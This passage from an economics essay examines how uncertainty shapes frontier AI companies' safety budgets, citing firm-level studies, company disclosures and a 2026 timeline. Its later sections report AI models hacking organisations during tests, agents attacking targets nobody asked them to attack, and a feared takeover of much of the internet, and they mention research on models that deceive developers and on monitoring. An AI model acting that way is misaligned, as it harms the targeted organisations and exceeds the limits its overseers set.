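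The paper covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic language and unqualified advice. It excludes catastrophic risks, which would mostly hurt people other than a travel agency's customers. A provider that follows customer demand will therefore spend its money on preventing the accidents customers notice.

Accidents enter the model as an average cost, so a wider spread of outcomes around that average does not affect its results. The effect of customer demand on the option to wait is inferred from how quickly customers are affected. They experience everyday errors within weeks, so postponing work to prevent those errors can reduce sales straight away, just as postponing a new model can. If the risks to customers and the risk of a catastrophe both became more uncertain, a provider might keep improving its chatbot filters but postpone research on models that deceive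 their developers. Its total safety budget might hardly change, even though it had stopped paying for protection against the worst outcomes.

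## What studies of firms show

Economists have measured how uncertainty affects company spending in many industries, but no known study covers AI safety budgets. The closest comparisons are computer security, pollution control and workplace safety, where companies also pay to prevent harm. There is more evidence on research spending than on these three areas, and the best evidence concerns ordinary investment in buildings, machines and staff.

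Because uncertainty usually rises along with bad news, a convincing study has to separate the spread of possible outcomes from the average.

### Ordinary investment

Surveys can separate how much demand a company expects from how unsure it is. Guiso and Parigi (1999), in *Investment and Demand Uncertainty*, used a survey in which Italian manufacturers gave probabilities for the future demand for their products. Investment responded less to demand at companies that were more uncertain. The effect was stronger at companies that could not easily reverse their investments, as the option to wait predicts, and at companies with substantial market power. Guiso and Parigi found that a shortage of cash did not explain the effect.

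Comparing companies can be misleading, because cautious managers may both report wide ranges for future demand and invest little. In *Why demand uncertainty curbs investment*, Bontempi, Golinelli and Parigi (2010) followed Italian manufacturers over time and found that ignoring lasting differences between companies would have misled them about how much uncertainty matters. After they accounted for those differences, uncertainty still reduced investment, but the effect weakened between 1996 and 2004 as the companies lost market power and could adjust their workforces more easily.

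Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, compared the investment of American companies with an index of uncertainty about government policy. The index combines newspaper coverage, tax provisions due to expire and disagreement among forecasters, as Karolyi explains in *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty*. When the index doubles, quarterly investment rates fall by about 8.7% on average, according to Purdue University (2017), where Gulen works. The fall is larger at companies whose investments are harder to reverse and at those that depend more on government spending.

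The index nearly tripled during the financial crisis. If every doubling has the same effect, a tripling lowers investment by about 13%. Karolyi mentions that investment fell by as much as a third during the crisis and its aftermath, so weak demand and scarce credit probably explain much of the drop.

Governments also tend to change policy unpredictably when the economy is in trouble, so this study only partly separates uncertainty from bad news. Gulen and Ion's result holds after many controls for general economic uncertainty. The difference between companies with reversible and irreversible investments is better evidence that some companies are waiting to invest, although bad news may also do more damage to a company with expensive machinery it can't sell.

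Two further studies find the same difference. Jirasavetakul and Spilimbergo built a similar index for Turkey and found that policy uncertainty affected companies' growth, investment and borrowing more in sectors with much irreversible investment. This comparison shows how much more one sector reacts than another, but not how far investment falls overall. *Does Policy Uncertainty Affect Mergers and Acquisitions?* (Bonaime, Gulen and Ion, 2016) finds that companies merge less when policy is uncertain, especially if the deal would be hard to undo.

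*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) is the closest study on AI policy, though it covers share returns, not safety spending. Shen sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles by type of AI risk and looked for companies whose shares move with each type of news. Coverage in one category peaked mainly when governments passed AI laws or companies made voluntary safety commitments, which Shen interprets as a sign that policy had become clearer. Companies whose shares do well on such news tend to invest more. This fits Gulen and Ion's result, but a new law changes the costs a company expects as well as its uncertainty about them.

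Oil drilling allows a cleaner test because futures prices show roughly what traders expect oil to cost, and the prices of options on those futures show how volatile they expect its price to be. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Kellogg, 2014) compared drilling in Texas with this expected volatility. Companies responded to changes in volatility by about as much as was optimal in a model of when to drill, and ignoring those changes would have cost them a significant amount of money. Expected volatility explained drilling better than past volatility did.

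However, companies do not always wait long enough before investing. *Real Option Exercise Empirical Evidence* shows that natural gas drillers respond to price volatility but systematically drill too early, losing much of the value of waiting. McDonald and Siegel's formula, under which a company should wait until a project is worth at least twice its cost, may therefore overstate how long real companies wait.

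*Measuring the Effects of Firm Uncertainty on Economic Activity*, which measures uncertainty from the text of company filings with the US securities regulator, finds that in periods of high uncertainty, investment responds about half as much to an unexpected rise in sales, and hiring about 30% less. Uncertainty affects decisions to start new projects, such as opening a plant, more than decisions to close or sell existing ones. If safety work follows the same pattern, uncertainty will discourage companies from starting safety programmes more than it will lead them to end existing ones.

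### An experiment in New Zealand

In *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Firm Decisions*, Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2023) changed companies' uncertainty by randomly varying the information they received. In 2021, about 4,000 New Zealand companies reported their plans for the next six months and the highest and lowest economic growth they thought possible. The working-paper version (Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion, 2022) describes the experiment in detail.

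The researchers then divided the companies into four groups. They told the first group nothing. They told the second that professional forecasters expected average growth of 4%, and the third that the gap between the forecasters' optimistic and pessimistic predictions was about 3.1 percentage points. They told the fourth both things. Six months later, about half the companies reported what they had actually done.

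All three messages made companies less uncertain on average, but two of them changed expected growth much more than the third. This difference let the researchers estimate the effect of uncertainty separately from that of expected growth. They measured uncertainty as the variance of a company's growth forecast, which is the square of its standard deviation. Companies that called the outlook "extremely uncertain" had a variance about 5 units higher than those that called it "quite uncertain". The table shows what the estimates imply for an increase of that size.

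| Decision over six months | Effect of a 5-unit rise in variance |
| --- | --- |
| Employment | Falls by about 3% |
| Stock of buildings and equipment | Falls by about 0.5% |
| Price of the main product | Falls by about 0.5% |
| Investing in a major new technology, or opening a facility | Becomes 10 to 12 percentage points less likely |
| Advertising | Rises |
| Research and development | No meaningful change |

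The 0.5% fall in buildings and equipment is larger than it looks. A company that usually adds 10% to its stock in six months would be cutting its investment by a twentieth. The estimate for new technology is surprisingly large, given that only 12% of companies had planned to invest in it.

Companies reacted this way even though the messages hardly changed their expectations for their own sales. The effects also remained after the researchers controlled for companies' uncertainty about those sales. An AI company might likewise hold back safety spending because the outlook for the whole industry is unclear, even if it is confident about its own revenue. Managers also said that if uncertainty rose, they would be much less likely to plan ten or more years ahead. Such caution would matter most for research into dangers that are still years away.

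This experiment separates uncertainty from bad news better than the other studies do, but it has weaknesses. Managers reported their own decisions, and did so during the Covid-19 pandemic. Most companies became less uncertain, so the evidence is clearer for falls in uncertainty than for rises. Managers said they would respond more strongly to a fall.

The size of the effect in New Zealand is also a poor guide to how a frontier AI company would react. A rise in uncertainty of two standard deviations lowered investment there by 0.61 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 among the listed American companies that Alfaro, Bloom and Lin studied. The average New Zealand company in the survey had 31 employees. Employment reacted more than four times as strongly at companies with fewer than ten workers as at those with more than 30. Kumar and colleagues suggest that small companies react more because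 they find it harder to raise money. The American estimate is therefore probably closer to the effect on a large AI company.

### Research and development

*Innovation Under Ambiguity and Risk* explains that, in theory, uncertainty can either raise or lower research spending. A company can decide whether to launch a product after finishing the research, so a wider range of possible revenues makes the research more valuable. Suppose the research costs 10 and launching the product costs another 100. If revenue is equally likely to be 110 or 90, the right to launch is worth only 5, and the company doesn't do the research. If revenue is equally likely to be 150 or 50, the right to launch is worth 25, and the company does the research. But a company can't recover what it spends on research, so uncertainty also gives it a reason to wait before starting.

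Published results are just as divided. Dirk Czarnitzki and Andrew Toole's *Patent Protection, Market Uncertainty, and R&D Investment* (2011) found that German manufacturers spent less on research when the market for their new products was more uncertain, though patents weakened the effect. Alfaro, Bloom and Lin also found that spending on intangible assets, which include research, grew more slowly when uncertainty was higher.

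In *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty*, Julian Atanassov, Brandon Julio and Tiecheng Leng found that American companies spent about 4.6% more on research in years when their state elected a governor than in other years. The rise was larger when the election was close. The law fixes the dates of these elections in advance, so a weak economy cannot cause them, and an election isn't usually bad news for the average company.

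Stein and Stone (2013), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment, Hiring, and R&D*, also found that uncertainty raises research spending, although it lowers investment and hiring. They separated uncertainty from bad news in much the same way as Alfaro and colleagues, who got a different result for intangible assets. The results may differ partly because Alfaro and colleagues' measure includes some general overheads, which a company may cut while protecting its research spending.

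The kind of uncertainty probably matters too. Uncertainty about who will win an election ends within months, while a research project often takes years, so a company can start the research before the election and decide whether to launch the product once it knows the new policy. Uncertainty about demand for a new kind of product may fade only as other companies start selling similar ones, which gives a company a reason to let others go first.

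Companies lose more by moving second when they have competitors. Atanassov and his co-authors found that uncertainty raised research spending more where markets were more competitive, and in later work Czarnitzki and Toole found that it reduced research spending less where companies faced strategic rivals. Similarly, ordinary investment by Italian manufacturers reacted less to uncertainty when they had less market power, and New Zealand companies with more competitors cut employment less. All this spending helps a company sell something, so the studies support the idea that competition protects capability research from uncertainty, but they do not show that it protects safety research.

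The election study also found larger increases at companies with more growth options, meaning opportunities to expand later if things go well. Frontier AI companies have many such opportunities, and capability research creates more of them. Research into whether a model deceives its testers creates fewer, though it may let a company release a model it would otherwise have held back.

None of these studies separates safety research from other research. Suppose an AI company spends $1 billion on research, including $60 million on safety. If uncertainty leads it to raise the total by 4.6% and all the new money goes to capability research, the safety share falls from 6% to 5.7%. An economist looking only at total research spending would see an increase, and would see the same increase if the company also moved $20 million from safety to capability research.

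Ambiguity complicates the comparison further, because a company can value the right to launch a product at 25 only if it has some idea of the probabilities. If it plans for the most pessimistic estimate, it will give little weight to the revenue of 150 and may not do the research. The same pessimism can make it spend more on safety, as with the $35 million safeguard.

### Computer security

Security managers have often increased their budgets only after an attack. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn argued in *Information Security Expenditures and Real Options* (2003) that waiting can be sensible for part of the budget. A breach shows the company where it needs protection, and if no breach comes, it has saved the money.

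Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore model a related problem in *The Iterated Weakest Link*. A company does not know which of its defences is weakest, but attackers repeatedly find and exploit it. The company can strengthen its defences in advance or wait for attacks to show which need strengthening. Böhme and Moore find that spending too little in advance is sometimes rational, even when effective defences are available. The best strategy depends on how much the company knows about future attacks and on the cost of improving its defences later.

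Uncertainty can lower or raise a security budget. In a simplified case, a company has five possible weaknesses, each of which costs $10 million to fix, and attackers will use only one. If the company waits, it suffers one attack, fixes that weakness and has no further trouble.

| Loss from the attack | Spending in advance if the company knows the weakness | Cost of fixing all five in advance | Cost of waiting, including the attack | Spending in advance if it does not know |
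| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30 million | $10 million | $50 million | $40 million | $0 |
| $60 million | $10 million | $50 million | $70 million | $50 million |

Not knowing where an attack will come reduces a company's advance spending from $10 million to nothing if an attack would cost $30 million, but raises it to $50 million if an attack would cost $60 million. The company waits to learn from an attack only if it can bear the loss. An AI company may well be able to bear the loss from everyday misuse of a chatbot, but not from the theft of a model's weights.

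Both works are mainly arguments about what a sensible company should do, and they do not measure how much uncertainty lowers actual security spending. A rise in spending after a breach does not show that uncertainty had held it down, because the breach also makes another attack look more likely, worries customers and leads directors to release money. A company that had neglected security would probably spend more afterwards too. A better test would compare companies that have not yet been attacked but differ in how much reason they have to expect useful information soon.

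### Pollution and workplace injuries

Pollution control comes closer to such a test, because courts sometimes make a rule uncertain for some companies but not others. In *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), Jackson Dorsey studied American power plants after a legal challenge left it unclear whether a federal air-pollution rule would apply in certain states. Plants in those states were less likely to install expensive pollution-control equipment than plants where the rule clearly applied.

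This is protective spending, much of it irreversible, and the uncertainty was about regulation, as it often is for AI companies. But the legal challenge also lowered the average benefit of the equipment. If the equipment costs $80 million and saves a plant $100 million when the rule applies, cutting the chance that it applies from 100% to 60% reduces the expected saving to $60 million. That is less than the equipment costs, so the plant would not buy it even if it could learn nothing by waiting. Dorsey's result is good evidence that doubt about whether a rule will apply delays protective spending, but weaker evidence that uncertainty would do so if the average benefit stayed the same.

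An AI company may be in the same position when lawmakers debate a safety requirement. If it expected the requirement to pass and now thinks the chances are even, it is more uncertain and also expects less benefit from complying early. It would also be more uncertain if it had previously thought the requirement very unlikely, but it would then have a stronger reason to prepare.

Companies seem to spend less on workplace safety when they are short of cash. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rise with a company's debt and after an unexpected fall in its cash flow, and decline after an unexpected improvement. Companies with higher injury rates were also worth less. Managers therefore seem to have cut safety spending that would have benefited the owners, as one would expect if they badly needed the money elsewhere.

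Cohn and Wardlaw did not study uncertainty, but Alfaro and colleagues found that uncertain companies save more cash. Together, the two results suggest that uncertainty could increase injuries by making managers more reluctant to spend cash. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. Injury rates are also an indirect measure of safety spending, since they can rise when managers hurry workers, even if the safety budget stays the same.

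Workplace injuries happen often enough to count, and a factory that cuts training may have more accidents within a year. The effects of cutting research into rare disasters take much longer to appear, so a shortage of cash could affect AI safety more than workplace safety, though this is a guess.

### Applying the evidence to AI safety teams

The studies agree most closely that uncertainty has a larger effect on investments companies cannot easily undo, a pattern found in Italy, Turkey and the United States. For an AI company, this suggests a larger effect on rebuilding its security systems or recruiting specialists than on compute it can move back to other work. The New Zealand results suggest that staff are not perfectly flexible, because companies there cut employment even though people are easier to move than buildings. Those companies may have stopped replacing people who left, and an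 AI safety team could shrink in the same way without any announced cut.

Investment fell by about 9% when policy uncertainty doubled in Gulen and Ion's study, and by about 18% when uncertainty about the company doubled in Alfaro and colleagues' study. If irreversible safety spending reacted the same way, a company that would have spent $1 billion on it would spend between $90 million and $180 million less. A safety budget made up mainly of pooled compute should fall by much less. These benchmarks are rough because they come from investment in buildings and machines at companies that differ greatly from AI developers. They suggest only that the effect is probably neither trivial nor overwhelming.

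Even an effect of that size would be hard to detect. Economists usually study hundreds or thousands of companies, whereas only a few train frontier models. Those few are growing so quickly that their safety spending could rise even if uncertainty held it back. If a company's safety compute would otherwise have doubled in six months, it would have grown by 41% in three. With a 9% reduction, it would still have grown by 29%. Researchers could avoid the problem by running an experiment inside the companies, in which they give safety managers randomly chosen information about the range of expert forecasts and ask how they would divide a budget. The answers might be informative, because the New Zealand managers' answers to hypothetical questions mostly matched what companies did in the earlier experiment.

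With so few companies, each also has more reason to watch the others. *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment* studies wells that companies drill on land where they already hold the rights and have drilled once. A company can learn from a neighbour's new well without losing oil to it, and gains little by drilling first. Published safety research is similar, because a company can use a rival's discovery about how to test models and loses few customers by not having made the discovery itself. Each company may therefore wait for its rivals to do the work, which won't get done if they all wait.

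The evidence is weakest for extreme losses. The companies in these studies mostly faced uncertainty about prices, sales and policy, where the worst outcome was a bad year or bankruptcy. Alfaro and colleagues measured uncertainty by the volatility of a company's share price. Because a share price cannot fall below zero, a possible disaster that would cost others ten times the company's value affects that measure no more than one that would only bankrupt the company. News coverage is not yet much help either, because none of the four news measures that Shen could construct covers failures of AI systems themselves. The security example suggests that very large losses could reverse the effect, but only if the company counts the losses as its own.

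Information about AI also arrives faster than information about most investments. In New Zealand, companies that became more uncertain were willing to pay more for economic forecasts, about 5% more when they moved from "quite" to "extremely" uncertain. A safety team that tests models also provides information that can reduce uncertainty, so it may gain support when uncertainty rises, even while the company postpones expensive safeguards.

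When companies can get answers sooner, waiting becomes more attractive but takes less time. In the earlier example of a safety programme worth 180 or 40, waiting a year for an answer reduced the benefit by 10. If the answer came after three months and the loss were only 2.5, waiting would be worth about 39 instead of 35, but the company would start nine months sooner. Its spending for the year might hardly change. But new models may raise new questions before the company has answered the old ones. If each new model gives it a reason to wait another three months, it can postpone the programme for years without ever expecting to wait more than three months.

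## What frontier AI companies disclose about their safety budgets

Frontier AI companies publish very little about what they spend on safety. The public figures include one week's compute at Anthropic, the cost of a monitoring system at OpenAI and an outsider's count of staff at four companies. Nobody has published a measure of how uncertain the companies were at the time.

### Compute

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to help outsiders follow the speed of AI development. It gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents that do it, and how the company divides its compute.

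Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety work from 13 to 20 July. Research compute excludes the compute that serves customers. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company called its estimate conservative, because when compute served safety and capability equally, it counted all of it as capability compute. If another 10% of research compute served both purposes equally and Anthropic had assigned half of it to safety, the safety share would have been 11%. Anthropic also cautioned that some safety research depends more on people than on compute, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

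News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives it as the safety share within the research that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of research compute that AI-driven research used, which would not measure safety work. Most of the reports support Soni's reading. If it is right, AI-driven research took at most half of the research compute, since 12% of half would account for the entire 6% used for safety.

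On that reading, the safety share could also rise without any change in policy. If AI-driven research used a fifth of the compute in July, 4.5% of the rest went to safety. If AI-driven research grew to half of all compute and safety kept the same share of each part, the overall safety share would rise from 6% to about 8%.

The sample week ended the day before OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into another company's systems. The 6% figure therefore predates most of the year's publicised incidents, which makes it a useful baseline if Anthropic publishes comparable figures regularly, as it plans to. But Anthropic has since postponed the main training run of its next model, which could raise the safety share even if safety research gets no extra compute. For example, if research normally uses 100 units of compute, including 6 for safety, and the postponed run would have used 30, the safety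 share rises to 8.6% during the delay.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports OpenAI's August estimate that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors. This is different from the share of the company's total resources that goes to safety. If the monitored work uses 100 units of compute, monitoring uses another 20, or a sixth of the combined total. If OpenAI monitors only a quarter of its computing this way, the monitoring adds 5% to the company's total use. The two companies' percentages therefore don't show that OpenAI spends more than three times as much on safety as Anthropic.

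OpenAI made a much larger promise in 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It said it would use 20% of its computing power for safety research, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. Within a year, OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left.

The value of a promise like that depends on the total it refers to. If a company promises 20% of the compute it has today, and its compute doubles every six months, the promised amount will be only 2.5% of its compute after eighteen months. The team's closure is weak evidence about uncertainty, because OpenAI could have come to expect less from the research, cared less about its results, or found a more profitable use for the chips.

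There is better evidence of competition for chips inside OpenAI. Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), which drew on interviews with 10 current and former employees. People close to the company said researchers who did not work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. In December 2025, chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, after a new Google model outperformed OpenAI's on independent benchmarks.

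Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment. Neither side was talking specifically about safety research. But if safety researchers also have to apply for credits, they could lose compute because of a strong rival, even when the company knows exactly how dangerous its models are.

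### Staff

When the companies declined to say how many people work on safety, a Bloomberg columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to count them. Mint reports that Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of an estimated workforce of more than 11,000.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It probably missed some people whose safety work is not public, but it also counted fellows on temporary contracts and people who took part in programmes that pay for reports of security flaws. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low. Anthropic said that its safety work is spread across all its key teams and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. None gave its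 own figure. Even if the true total were three times as high, safety staff would make up only about a tenth of employees.

The changes that followed are hard to judge without an agreed count of existing safety staff. In November, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects. That would nearly double its safety staff if Glass.ai's count is right, but add only a fifth if the company already had 500 people on safety. The employees being moved are about 2% of the roughly 5,300 that thezvi reports from the company's prospectus.

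### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the filing that tells investors about its business and risks. A public version followed in October. Wang and Soni read a September draft and found no figure for safety spending, only the warning mentioned earlier about unclear returns. Anthropic also called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and told investors that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive AI talent and safety.

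These warnings are weak evidence that uncertainty was holding the budget down. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves against shareholders who might later complain that nobody warned them. "Unclear" returns may also mean a low average, a wide range or both, and only the wide range is uncertainty in the sense used here. The length of the warnings is weak evidence too. Anthropic devoted about 80 of the draft's 261 main pages to risks, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted about 38 of 277, but Anthropic may simply face more kinds of risk or have more cautious lawyers.

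The draft has more information about the cost of delaying new models. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace in his September essay. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes similar pressure on OpenAI, which was also preparing to go public. Both companies needed steadily better models to justify valuations in the trillions of dollars.

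By a rough estimate, a six-week delay could cost Anthropic more than it spends on safety compute in six months. Anthropic spent more on computing in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. If it spent $10 billion in those six months, used half of it for research, and devoted 6% of that half to safety, its safety compute would have cost $300 million. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, so losing only 5% of revenue during a six-week delay would cost it about $390 million.

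The *Journal* put Anthropic's cloud computing commitments at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, close to the $475 billion given earlier. They include $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft. Thezvi's own total, from the public version, is roughly $800 billion.

Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June. If it pays the $450 billion in equal yearly amounts, this would cover two to three years of payments without any revenue. Its operations also brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. A shortage of cash is therefore an unlikely reason for a small safety budget in the summer of 2026, though managers looking several years ahead may have felt less comfortable. The November share sale raised another $81 billion, Ortutay reports. Anthropic announced its largest known expansion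 of safety work eleven days after the shares began trading, but it already had enough money before the sale to reassign 100 people.

Thezvi also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic postponed its own training run about five weeks after the filing, so a company's statements to investors about its future restraint can evidently go out of date quickly.

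### Incidents and responses in 2026

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the year's main incidents. The table shows these incidents alongside the changes in safety work that companies announced.

| Date in 2026 | Incident or disclosure | Change in safety work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its AI hacked the start-up Hugging Face | |
| 30 July | Anthropic says Claude hacked three organisations during tests | |
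| 5 August | Meta's Muse model hacks a company during a security test | |
| 18 August | | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and more monitoring |
| 12 September | | Amodei calls for a slower pace and promises to admit outside evaluators |
| 18 September | Google says Gemini hacked three companies in May, during a test | |
| 28 September | OpenAI researchers raise safety concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI halts the model's rollout |
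| 30 November | | Anthropic delays a training run and moves more than 100 employees to safety |

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause applied to models it meant to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company used the time to make its research environments more secure and extend its monitoring, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that OpenAI moved resources towards safety. According to Constantin, Anthropic saw no need in August for its own pause.

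By November, Anthropic had changed its mind. It delayed training, paused general releases and, while testing continued, restricted the internal use of one model, as IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop a more powerful one, so that researchers can examine the new model first. Smaller research projects went ahead as usual. Anthropic said it would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by January.

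### Three explanations for the same increase

Safety spending rose after the incidents, but three quite different kinds of company could have produced that pattern. In the earlier example, a programme costs 100 and prevents harm worth 180 if a danger is serious and 40 if it is mild.

The first company thinks the two cases are equally likely. It expects a benefit of 110, which is more than the cost, but waits for news. An incident then convinces it that the danger is 90% likely to be serious, and the company starts.

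The second company puts the chance of serious danger at only 20%. It expects a benefit of 68, so it would reject the programme even if it had to decide immediately. After the incident, its estimate also rises to 90%, and it starts the programme.

The third company also begins at 20%, but learns nothing from the incident. It starts because angry customers, employees or lawmakers would otherwise cost it 50 this year.

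| Reason for the increase | Expected benefit before the incident | Expected benefit after | Spending before | Spending after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company was waiting for information | 110 | 166 | 0 | 100 |
| The expected risk rose | 68 | 166 | 0 | 100 |
| Outside pressure rose | 68 | 118 | 0 | 100 |

Uncertainty had held back spending only at the first company. An outsider who sees the last two columns cannot tell which company is which.

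Amodei's public reasons for wanting more caution suggest that he saw a higher expected risk from AI, not just more uncertainty about it, though a chief executive's public reasons may be incomplete. In September, he said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Later evidence also pointed to a higher risk. Ortutay reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

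A company can easily reverse a decision to monitor agents more closely or move engineers to safety, so waiting for information is a poor reason for not having started this new spending sooner. It is a better explanation for the timing of Anthropic's security work, which Mathur reports includes replacing outside software with the company's own.

The incidents may also have increased uncertainty. Before July, few people had reason to wonder what hundreds of cooperating agents might do without permission. If a company now thinks very good and very bad outcomes are both more likely, it has a stronger reason to hold back a model until it knows more, as in the earlier release example. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic fit this explanation, but they fit equally well if the companies simply expect more harm on average, which would also give them less reason to hurry.

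Outside pressure was strong by September. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". But President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules, so a company that wanted to please the White House had no obvious reason to slow down.

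Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for the delay either. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, and one day is a short period to judge by, but the rise weakens the assumption that shareholders will always see safety spending as a loss.

Anthropic announced its delay soon after the share sale. It may also have waited on purpose, since managers preparing to sell shares have a reason to postpone announcements that might worry buyers. However, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, had said on 5 November that the company would soon describe new steps on safety and security (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement). Buyers therefore knew that new steps were coming, but not that they would include a six-week delay.

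### Data that would tell them apart

The most useful evidence would be a company's own written estimates, from before an incident, of what a safety programme was worth and what it would cost. If managers had judged the programme worth more than its cost but postponed it until they knew more, uncertainty was delaying the spending. If they had judged it not worth its cost, a later increase in spending would need another explanation. Spending records would also help.

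| Evidence | Waiting for information | Higher expected risk | Outside pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company's estimate before the incident | Worth the cost, but postponed | Not worth the cost | Not worth the cost |
| When spending rises | When managers learn of the incident | When managers learn of the incident | When the public learns of it |
| What rises most | Work whose cost the company cannot recover | Work that reduces the danger most | Work that outsiders can see |
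| When public attention fades | Spending continues | Spending continues while the estimate stays high | Spending falls |

The timing of Google's safety spending could show whether the company responded to new information or to public pressure. Google's model hacked the three companies in May, but Google did not report this until 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. If Google's managers knew months before the public did, and safety spending rose as soon as they found out, the information itself affected spending. A rise that began only in September would suggest public pressure. Testing this would require monthly spending figures and the date on which managers learned of the hacking.

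A company's response to good news would also be informative. If researchers showed that one of two competing safeguards worked well and the other did not, while the danger stayed the same, a company that had been waiting to choose between them should buy the better one. But a company under outside pressure would have no new reason to spend unless its critics started demanding that particular safeguard.

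Outside researchers may see such evidence without being free to publish it. Anthropic gave METR access to sensitive internal data on the speed of its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. A company would probably have similar objections to publishing a full account of how it divides its chips among projects.

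Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures such as the share of its compute that goes to safety. The evaluators could also read the minutes of budget meetings and report how many safety programmes managers had approved in principle and then postponed, with the dates and the reason given for each. This would help to show how uncertainty affects safety spending, and the evaluators would not have to name the programmes or reveal how the company trains its models.

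## What economy-wide uncertainty shocks show

AI companies keep their records of how they set safety budgets private, but decades of data on whole economies are public. Economists use these data to study uncertainty shocks, which are unexpected rises in uncertainty that are not themselves good or bad news about the average outcome. Most of this research concerns wars, financial crises and government policy, but a recent study by Juan Reyes of King's College London concerns AI.

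### Measuring uncertainty across an economy

Economists can't observe uncertainty directly, so many use the volatility of share prices as a sign of it. The VIX index, for example, uses option prices to measure how much investors expect American shares to move over the next month. *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (Bloom, 2009) finds that when shares are more volatile, profit growth varies more between companies and forecasters disagree more about the economy. But the VIX can also rise because investors have become less willing to take risks.

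Other economists measure uncertainty by counting newspaper articles. Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis built the policy uncertainty index that Gulen and Ion used in their study of investment. It is based mainly on the share of articles in ten American newspapers that contain words for the economy, policy and uncertainty. Such an index can cover almost any subject, but it also rises whenever editors take more interest in that subject.

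Kyle Jurado, Sydney Ludvigson and Serena Ng measure uncertainty by how hard the economy is to forecast. In *Measuring Uncertainty* (2015), they forecast more than a hundred economic series and estimate how large the unpredictable part of each is likely to be. Predictable changes, such as the jump in toy sales every December, don't add to this measure. They found only three major episodes of uncertainty in about fifty years, all around deep recessions, whereas Bloom counted 17 jumps in share volatility over a similar period.

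The measures can differ widely. Ahir, Bloom and Furceri (2025) report in *Uncertainty about Uncertainty* that the newspaper index for the United States reached a record in 2025. The VIX rose to 32 that April, which was high but not extreme, and a monthly survey of almost 1,000 American businesses showed no surge through June. If the newspaper index was right, a global recession was possible. Ahir and colleagues think the true level of uncertainty lay somewhere between the newspaper index and the survey, partly because intense coverage of American politics may have pushed the index too high.

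### Tracing the effect of a shock

Most studies estimate the effect of uncertainty with a vector autoregression, a set of equations that forecasts each variable from the recent past of all of them. In a simplified version with two variables, U is the number of points by which an uncertainty index exceeds its normal level, and I is the percentage by which investment differs from normal. Suppose that monthly data give

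U this month = 0.5 · U last month + surprise

I this month = 0.6 · I last month − 0.2 · U last month + surprise

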